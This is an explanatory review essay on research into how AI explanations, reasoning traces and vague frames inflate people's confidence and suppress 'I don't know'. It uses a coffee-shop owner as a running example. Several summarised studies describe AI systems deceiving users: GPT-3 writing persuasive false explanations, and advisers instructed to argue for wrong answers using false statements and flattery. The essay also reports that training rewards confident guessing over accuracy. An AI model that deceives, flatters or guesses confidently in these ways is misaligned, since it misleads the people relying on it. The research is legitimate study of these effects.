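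But "trust" is an ordinary word. Readers of jargon assume that someone else knows the missing step, whereas the owner supplied it herself when she read "trust" as "late deliveries". This could leave her worse off than they are. Cruz and Lombrozo cite earlier work in which explanations without jargon made people confident in their own understanding, while replacing plain words with jargon made them more inclined to defer to experts. If the owner had read that her shop suffered from "relational attrition", she might have asked someone what it meant.

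Unlike a circular explanation, a frame also indicates which facts matter. Being told that crushed candy gives off light because it is crushed doesn't help anyone decide what to check next. The frame "a trust problem" at least gives the owner a reason to check her delivery records and inbox, though she may not do it.

The experiments on jargon also mainly measured satisfaction. A reader may find the candle explanation satisfying without becoming surer that candles cause cancer, whereas the owner did become surer of a cause. The experiments also did not record whether satisfied people stopped looking for better explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon in language models' answers could encourage people to end a search too early, but they did not test this.

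### Counting borrowed knowledge as one's own

People can also feel knowledgeable because of how they obtained an explanation, regardless of what it contains. The psychologist Matthew Fisher describes nine experiments on internet search that he published with Goddu and Keil in 2015. Half of the participants looked up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and the other half received the answers they would have found online. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful.

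Fisher concludes that people mistake information they can look up for information they already have. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect of searching in four experiments. But *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. The effect may therefore depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

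*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may likewise count what an AI could tell them as their own knowledge, and that they will do so more if they mistake an authority's shallow explanation for a deep one.

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested chatbots directly. They gave 102 university students four general questions, again including how zippers work. ChatGPT-4.5 had already written detailed explanations for all four. One group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned these prepared texts. Another group read the same texts on a screen without knowing their source, and a control group read nothing. The students rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, then wrote it and rated what they had written.

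Ratings fell most in the group that used the chatbot. The fall was 0.54 points larger than among students who only read the texts (p = 0.030), and 0.90 points larger than in the control group (p < 0.001). The chatbot group and the text group read the same explanations, so the 0.54-point difference must come from something other than the content. It might come from the act of asking, or from knowing that the answer came from ChatGPT, which the text group did not know.

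The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the other readers. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on what appears to be the same experiment, adds that their explanations were less accurate. The larger fall may therefore be partly a fair judgment of weaker explanations. But these students had not foreseen how weak their explanations would be, perhaps because they read less carefully when they could ask a chatbot.

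With about 34 students per group and only four questions, the experiment gives a rough estimate at best. A standard error of 0.25 means the difference between the two reading groups could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about one point. The texts also contained real explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether people accept empty ones. Still, it suggests that the owner might have been a little less sure of herself if she had read the same reply in a trade magazine.

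### True details about part of a system

In Chromik and colleagues' study, participants played private lenders who had to work out how an AI system predicted borrowers' risk of defaulting. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, shaded to show how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. For example, a lender might see that having three or more dependants had lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Each explanation covered a single borrower, and participants had to infer the general pattern themselves.

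Forty people did this on a video call with a researcher, and another 107 did it online without supervision. They rated their understanding of the system on a seven-point scale at several stages.

| When people rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the system worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
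| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group felt they understood more after seeing the explanations. Part of that gain could come from practice, because everyone first saw the predictions without explanations and so had spent more time with the system by the second rating. Both groups then averaged fewer than three correct answers out of eight (2.85 supervised and 2.66 online), compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but less than a rating above the middle of the scale suggests.

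An assistant may not be able to cure false resolution just by asking users to explain themselves first, as Rozenblit and Keil's procedure seems to suggest. The rows on writing show that it significantly lowered supervised participants' ratings, but online neither writing nor the test made a significant difference. Online participants lowered their ratings only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong. They had also spent less time writing, an average of 6.7 minutes compared with 10.9 for supervised participants. People may not notice the gaps in an explanation they write quickly.

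The explanations of individual predictions were real. People made mistakes when they used them to infer how the whole system worked, partly because the shading hid how facts about a borrower affected one another. A frame can lead to the same mistake. The owner may be right that one customer left because of a late parcel but wrong to explain the whole fall that way.

### Explanations as placebos

A person who asks to use a photocopier "because I need to make copies" has given a reason in form only, since the request already implies it. Psychologists call such explanations placebic, after placebos. Ellen Langer and colleagues studied them in 1978 and argued that people sometimes respond to them mindlessly. More recently, Shymanski and colleagues found that users rated placebic explanations of an AI system just as satisfying as explanations they could act on.

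Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, looked for a placebo effect in explanations written by language models. A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned data about each prediction into a short explanation. The same two models then acted as judges in five experiments. Because the study had no human readers, it can only suggest what to look for in people.

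In the first experiment, the judges estimated how far off each prediction was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.33 with only basic information about the prediction and 3.81 with the full data. Adding the written explanation raised it to 3.92, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). Most of the rise came from the data. However, judges with both the data and the explanation were not significantly more accurate than judges with neither.

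In the second experiment, some judges received a placebo explanation, which was written for a different week and so discussed the wrong prediction. Average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.90 with a placebo and 3.95 with the real one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever it says. Their results support this only weakly. The real explanation raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), but the placebo narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.051). The difference between the two was not significant either, but this doesn't show that they had the same effect.

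Their last experiment produced a much larger effect. The researchers altered the household's past electricity use, making it implausibly low in winter and implausibly high in summer, and had the program make new predictions from the false figures. Judges had to say whether each prediction was reliable. They caught 30% of the unreliable predictions without an explanation but only 15% with one. On the unaltered data, they correctly accepted 95% of predictions without an explanation and 98% with one. The explanations seem to have made judges more likely to accept predictions, reliable or not.

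The writing models had described the strange figures as if they made sense. A frame could hide a similar fault in the owner's data. If her software counted regulars who had changed their email address as new customers, part of the recorded fall in repeat orders would be a counting error, but "a trust problem" would seem to explain it just as well as a real fall.

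## Do AI explanations raise confidence more than judgment?

Lukassen and colleagues used language models as judges in their experiments, but other researchers have given AI explanations to people. Whether the explanations made people overconfident depends partly on which kind of confidence the researchers measured.

After reading the reply, the coffee shop's owner might be confident in the AI's answer that her shop has a trust problem. She might be confident in her own answer, that late deliveries caused the fall, even if she thinks little of the assistant. She might also feel that she understands the matter, because she can picture how a late parcel would lose her a regular customer. An explanation could raise one of these without raising the others. The main experiments measured confidence in the AI's answer or in people's own answers, using questions whose correct answers the researchers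 knew, and none of them gave people a frame.

### How well readers judge a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured people's confidence in an AI's answers. The 301 participants saw answers and explanations from three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high school physics, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model had answered each one correctly.

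The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how likely the model was to write A, B, C or D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability that it would respond "true".

They measured discrimination with AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a person who is always surer of correct answers scores 1. The owner's twenty diagnoses, 12 correct and 8 incorrect, make 96 such pairs. She was surer of the correct diagnosis in 35 pairs, surer of the incorrect one in 15, and equally sure of both in 46. With ties counted as half, her AUC is 58/96, or 0.60, both before and after the assistant's replies.

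Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did about as well as the owner, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so these models had an internal signal of their uncertainty that their explanations didn't convey to readers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had said that a model has no such signal.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, though the choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers included more hard questions than usual to get a wide range of model probabilities. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the low AUCs, because they don't depend on how confident people are overall.

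In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some replies gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, without reasons. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident without reasons. But the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without reasons. The researchers calculated a Bayes factor of 0.23 for this difference, which means the data were about four times as probable if the extra text had no effect on discrimination as if it had one.

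Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may encourage the problem, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. But length can't explain the owner's reaction, because the reply she read was very short.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The second set of experiments also varied how sure the model sounded, by beginning explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". This wording strongly affected how much people believed the answer, so one possible remedy is to have the model express doubt when its internal probability is low. For GPT-3.5, the researchers used "not sure" for probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above that.

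The researchers simulated this rule rather than having people use an assistant that followed it. They had assigned the wordings without regard to the model's probability, so some explanations happened to have the wording the rule required. They kept people's ratings of those explanations and discarded the rest. The table compares these ratings with those from people who read ordinary explanations. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into groups by confidence.

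| Model | AUC, ordinary explanations | AUC, matched wording | Calibration error, ordinary explanations | Calibration error, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| PaLM2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.69 | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |

These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was still 0.65. Another experiment, with 81 people and differently reworded explanations, gave similar results. The simulation can't show how people would react to an assistant that regularly told them it wasn't sure. They might learn to rely on the warning or stop noticing it. The three models are also far behind current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed.

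Matched wording helped people judge which of the model's answers were right, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. Those with multiple-choice questions also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Recognising a doubtful answer did not help them, because they did not know what to replace it with. The owner would have more use for a warning, since she can check her courier's records.

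A frame makes no definite claim, so it is less clear what an assistant should be unsure about when it offers one. Someone would first have to turn the frame into a definite claim, such as "late deliveries caused the fall", and ask the model how probable that is.

### What reasoning traces do to self-assessment

Many assistants now show a reasoning trace, either in full or in summary. The trace is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces help people reason and judge their own work. They gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with an AI chat beside them. One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning. The last group saw the full trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

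The main measure was participants' confidence in their own answers, which they rated after each problem. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved. The researchers offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
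| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Confidence in their own answers, out of 100 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| AUC of that confidence | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Both kinds of trace raised trust without improving performance. People who saw the full trace solved fewer problems than the other groups. They also overestimated their scores significantly more than people who saw only answers. All three groups estimated their scores at about the same level, so the full-trace group overestimated more because it scored lower.

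People who saw full traces were almost as confident in the AI's answers as those who saw summaries (77.9 versus 76.5 out of 100), whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident. The answer-only group didn't rate their confidence in the AI's answers, so the experiment can't show whether seeing any trace, full or summarized, raised it.

The full trace may not be the cause of the lower scores. Those traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a model that shows its complete reasoning, while the other groups used GPT-5. The researchers picked problems on which both models scored five out of ten, but one model's mistakes could still be more convincing than the other's. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner because GPT-5 produced both. In that comparison, trust rose by 0.22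 points and performance stayed the same.

Participants' own accounts suggest why traces didn't help more. In the full-trace group, 35% said they mostly took their answers from the AI, and only 21% said they worked out an answer first, then compared it with the AI's reasoning. In the summary group, the shares were 28% and 29%. People who said they planned and checked their thinking when using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

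Some of the same researchers had found a similar overestimate before. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 LSAT problems with AI. According to Koch's summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), the participants scored about three points higher than the norm for people without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

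People also overestimate themselves without AI, so this result alone doesn't show that AI caused the overestimate. A more distinctive result is that the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but with AI this pattern became flatter or disappeared. Koch suggests that AI makes everyone's output look similarly good, and that people judge themselves by that output. The owner could make the same mistake if she judged how well she had thought about her shop by how neat the frame was.

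### Is fluency the cause?

Fernandes and colleagues think people overrate themselves partly because a fluent trace makes the exchange pleasant, and people mistake that pleasant feeling for a sign that they are doing well. Schwarz's account of fluency describes the same kind of error.

The researchers base this on a questionnaire that participants filled in after the problems. Both kinds of trace raised the chat's "hedonic appeal", meaning how interesting, exciting and novel people found it, from 0.73 to about 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3. People who found the chat more appealing also overestimated themselves more. Trust predicted overestimation too, but only appeal remained significant when the researchers put both into one statistical model. They conclude that a general good feeling contributes more to overestimation than a considered judgment that the AI is reliable.

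But the appeal ratings covered excitement and novelty, and the analysis left out a separate part of the same questionnaire on clarity, efficiency and ease of use, which seems closer to fluency. The effect mediated by appeal was also tiny, at about a seventh of a problem out of ten. Since people rated the chat after finishing, those who thought they had done well may have liked it for that reason. The groups with traces did not estimate significantly higher scores than the answer-only group, so there was little inflated self-assessment to explain.

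Full traces may not be easy to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) had people rate traces from R1, a reasoning model. The raters found raw traces the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding, and summaries easier. If easier reading inflated self-assessment, summaries should have inflated it more than full traces, but Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference. However, their participants did not report a heavier workload with full traces, perhaps because many only skimmed them.

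The ratings of R1's traces are also these experiments' closest measure of felt understanding, but not a very close one. They measure how well people could follow the model's text, whereas the owner feels she understands why her customers left. In the full-trace group of Fernandes and colleagues, 31% described using the trace as a guide through the problems. The researchers interpret this as an illusion of understanding, but they did not ask people how well they understood the problems.

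### Reasons for false answers

An explanation can be more harmful when the answer it supports is wrong. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then saw the AI's verdict on each statement, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. The ratings measured belief in the statement, which is close to confidence in the AI's answer because that answer was a verdict on the statement.

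GPT-3 wrote the explanations. To get a deceptive one, the researchers gave it a true headline and had it complete the sentence "This is false because", or did the reverse with a false headline. They generated several explanations for each headline and kept the most relevant and least repetitive, so the experiment tested the more convincing deceptive explanations.

Even without explanations, false verdicts raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Explanations thus increased the effect of a false verdict by a little under half.

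Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty or emotion made the deceptive explanations more persuasive. People's first ratings may also have already leaned the right way, which would leave honest explanations less room to move them. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

People were less likely to believe a false headline when the deceptive explanation for it was logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. Their belief was 0.35 points lower than when the explanation was valid. For true headlines, invalid reasoning made no significant difference. An explanation can therefore help people reject a bad answer by showing them a flaw they could not see in a bare verdict. But "a trust problem" contains no argument, so the owner has no faulty step to notice.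 Knowing her trade may not protect her either, because deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more among people who thought they knew more about the topic.

### When the evidence is one click away

The best evidence against the idea that explanations inflate confidence comes from an experiment on fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the system's uncertainty. The control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open two documents the system had used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reprints the experiment.

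Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, then rated their confidence in that decision. The rating therefore measured confidence in their own judgment about the AI. The type of explanation had no significant effect on this confidence, on trust, or on how often people used the verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and people were fairly good at spotting the wrong ones. Those who read reasons for the verdict used 76% of the correct verdicts and 39% of the incorrect ones, compared with 73% and 36% in the control group.

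The result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The researchers recruited about 70 people per group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. The rise in trust that Fernandes and colleagues found with summaries was about 0.3 standard deviations, which an experiment this size would miss more often than find. The control group also saw the AI's certainty as a percentage. People took it seriously, using 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. So the experiment shows what explanations add when readers already have a percentage and the evidence in front of them, which is not how most people use an assistant.

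Explanations can also improve judgment. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people monitor their own thinking when the explanations showed how the model's reasoning differed from their own. Most explanations in the other experiments only justified the model's answer.

Warren and colleagues also recorded whether people looked at the evidence, which the other experiments did not. In the control group, 83% of people opened every document, compared with only 55% to 57% of those who read an explanation. As Nguyen's account would predict, people with an explanation stopped looking sooner. Stopping early did no measurable harm here, probably because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people who skipped a document had often already read its main point. The shop reply didn't summarise any delivery records, so if it also leads the owner to stop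 looking, she misses everything they contain.

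## Do people still say "I don't know" when AI has an answer?

The coffee shop's owner could have decided that she didn't yet know why orders fell, and checked the courier's records before settling on a cause. Suspension of judgment means declining to answer because one does not know enough. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people rarely suspend judgment once an AI has offered them an answer, even a wrong one. Paying people for accuracy and showing them their results both seem to help, but a frame seldom produces results clear enough to learn from.

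### Questions the AI got wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

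In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI had failed to reply to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers the model had written in advance. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it. The researchers counted even a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer, so some people who stopped saying "I don't know" may still have felt unsure.

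The third experiment measured how sure participants felt. Among those not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers was 28% without AI and only 10% with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. By contrast, earlier research, mostly on advice from other people, usually found that people give advice too little weight. They tend to move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when splitting the difference would be more accurate.

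Most participants seem to have copied the AI. Two of the 18 prepared answers happened to include a detail the researchers accepted as correct (that the turtle is green and that a football team wears white). Someone who copied every prepared answer would have been right up to 11% of the time, about as often as the unpaid groups with AI were.

These results also show that people can become falsely certain without an assistant that tailors its answers to please them, since the prepared answers did not depend on what a participant believed. But the experiments do not show that clear writing caused this certainty, because no group received the same answers in clumsy or hesitant prose. People may have trusted the AI simply because they expected it to be right.

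### Paying for accuracy

In the last three experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they withheld an answer. In the fourth experiment, they got a reminder of this before every question. That experiment also omitted the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged guessing in the third. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines.

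| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Withheld, without AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. Paid participants consulted it slightly less, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in the third experiment and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth. In the fifth, they couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answer, so those who did better must have rejected it more often. But payment fell far short of restoring "I don't know" responses, and even paid participants withheld at most 8% of their answers when they had AI.

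Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people withhold more answers and that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments gave clear evidence of this weakening. In Experiment 4, for example, payment raised the rate of withheld answers by about nine percentage points without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be chance. AI and payment seem to have worked largely independently, with AI having by far the larger effect.

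The confidence ratings suggest why payment did so little. A penalty for errors makes people careful only if they suspect they might be wrong, and paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5. Under this payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Someone who really has a 73.5% chance gains an average of 4.7 cents per question by answering, so these participants had no apparent reason to hold back. But they got 17% right and 81% wrong, losing about 6.4 cents per question, and would have done better to leave every question blank. The owner's inflated confidence led to a similar mistake, making a useful survey look like a waste of money.

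People without AI also answered too often. In the paid condition, they withheld only 21% of their answers, even though their average confidence was 38. The sums at stake were small, and nobody has tested whether a larger loss or a risk to their reputation would make people with AI say "I don't know" more often.

### Was it unreasonable to follow the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, participants who said "I don't know" less often cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know the advice was wrong, and anyone whose own assistant usually answers film questions correctly had some reason to expect the same here. When the researchers put the six questions to three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models got many right, though all three failed to identify Monica's car. People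 are better off if they say "I don't know" less often because a reliable assistant has told them the answer. The experiments show that people fail to notice wrong answers about things they hardly know, but not how they behave when the AI is usually right.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants worked on seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, of the kind used in the studies of hard-to-read fonts. Some could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting one to others, always with a short rationale.

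In the first, people consulted the AI on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 46% of the problems. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Because right and wrong AI answers were about equally common, people with access were right about 51% of the time overall. That was about five points better than people working alone, but their confidence was almost 12 points higher (77.0% versus 65.3%). Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI.

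Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They say surrender is not inherently irrational, because the AI's answer may be better than the person's own. Across the three experiments, they classed as surrender 73% of the cases in which people consulted the AI and its answer was wrong.

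That figure is probably too high. The researchers counted anyone who gave the AI's wrong answer, but that answer tempts people even without AI, and people working alone failed more than half of the problems. Some participants would have made the same mistake without help, and others may have thought about the AI's answer and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the AI misled people. The researchers also didn't measure an "I don't know" option, so these experiments concern overreliance (following AI output when it is wrong), not suspension of judgment.

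### Seeing the results

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave told some participants immediately after each problem whether they were right, and paid them $0.20 plus a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in a group without pay or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% versus 88%), so they were more selective and not just more suspicious.

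The experiment cannot separate the effects of pay and feedback, because the same people received both. On a single problem, these people were right 64% of the time without AI, but only 46% of the time when the AI was set to be wrong. In the group without pay or feedback, the figures were 42% and 31%. The group with pay and feedback therefore did better overall, but the gap between working alone and having a wrong AI available was no smaller.

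Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without paying participants for accuracy. In each of their four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer, using false statements if necessary. On the first four questions, a helpful version always argued for the correct answer, an unhelpful version always argued for the wrong one, and a mixed version argued for the correct answer half the time. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

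The table shows the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer on that last question. The first two rows come from separate experiments, which ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. The other two rows come from an experiment that randomly assigned 420 people to its conditions. There, the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

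| Last question | Feedback on earlier questions | Switched, helpful AI | Switched, unhelpful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they were sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were sure about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to rely on the helpful AI more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (the gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). Even with feedback, 61% of people followed the unhelpful AI on a question they were unsure about.

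From feedback, people learned how accurate the AI had been, but not whether its latest answer was right. In the third row, two-thirds of people gave up a correct answer they had been very sure of because an AI with a perfect record argued against it. That record gave them good reason to trust the AI, even though it was wrong this time.

People without feedback still caught some errors. On the first four questions of the same experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but only 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted its false arguments did not become warier of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

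Trust in the AI also started high. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. When the adviser disagreed with people on the first question, they switched answers 83% of the time if it was GPT-5 and 50% if it was a human. A good record therefore had little room to increase trust in the AI, and feedback mattered mainly when it exposed mistakes.

The conversation itself added to the effect. In the third experiment, some people only got a message stating which answer was correct. On the last question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who talked to the AI. Some of that difference may come from clear explanations, as Nguyen would expect, but the AI could also answer objections and flatter people. In a later analysis of the conversations, flattery was the only tactic in the AI's first message that predicted whether the AI would succeed. That fits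 the view that agreement causes the harm, although the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

These assistants were trying to persuade people of an answer someone else had chosen. An ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake might argue for it less persistently, or withdraw it when a user objects.

### Feedback on a frame

All these experiments used questions with a known answer, such as those about films, so the AI could reply with a specific answer. A frame like "a trust problem" leaves the owner to work out the cause herself, so she might be less tempted to stop saying "I don't know". She could accept the frame and still be unsure which broken promise drove people away. But she might also stop doubting without noticing, because agreeing that the fall is a trust problem doesn't feel like answering a question. Nobody has tested which happens more often.

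Feedback is also harder to get outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues gave participants in their experiments four clear verdicts in a single session, but they point out that results elsewhere often come late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come.

The owner could face all of these difficulties. If her regulars buy coffee every six weeks, she will have to wait at least that long to see whether a new courier has helped. Customers who have already left may never hear that deliveries have improved, so orders could stay low even if late parcels were the cause. If orders recover, the courier may not be the reason. And she will never see what would have happened if she had kept the old courier and lowered her prices.

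The vagueness of the frame makes this worse. If the new courier changes nothing, the owner has some evidence against late deliveries as the cause, but she can still believe in "a trust problem" and decide that the slow emails lost her customers. She would then blame her own diagnosis rather than the assistant's frame, and would learn little about whether to believe its next one. With only a few such problems a year, she could need years to get even four results as clear as those in the experiment.

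## Do assistants' clear frames track the truth?

The coffee shop's owner can't learn from her own results how far to trust an assistant's frames, so she has to rely on what researchers know about the models. As the earlier calculation showed, "a trust problem" is evidence only if the assistant says it more often to shops that lost customers over late deliveries than to other shops. Most research on models addresses the related question of whether they give clear answers more readily when the answers are right.

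### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and found that nine of ten popular tests marked answers only as right or wrong.

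They propose subtracting points for errors. If an answer should be at least t likely to be right before a model gives it, the penalty is t / (1 − t), and the model can expect:

**expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)**

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets ten more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. With a penalty of three points per error, the second would score −20 and the first would still score 60.

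In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard on four leading models from 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The researchers also told the models how each answer would be scored. The models declined more often when the penalty for errors was higher, but at penalties of three and nine points, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

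Models can learn to decline to answer, though some do it far better than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models could classify invented species or answer "NA". The best model wrongly classified 0.5% of the species, and the worst 92%.

Penalties for errors would do less to improve frames. "A trust problem" can't be marked wrong against an answer key, so an assistant that offers it can get credit for being helpful without risking a penalty. "Late deliveries caused the fall" is riskier for the assistant but easier for the owner to check.

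### Ratings that reward polish

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) both argue that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so this training can reward confidence over accuracy.

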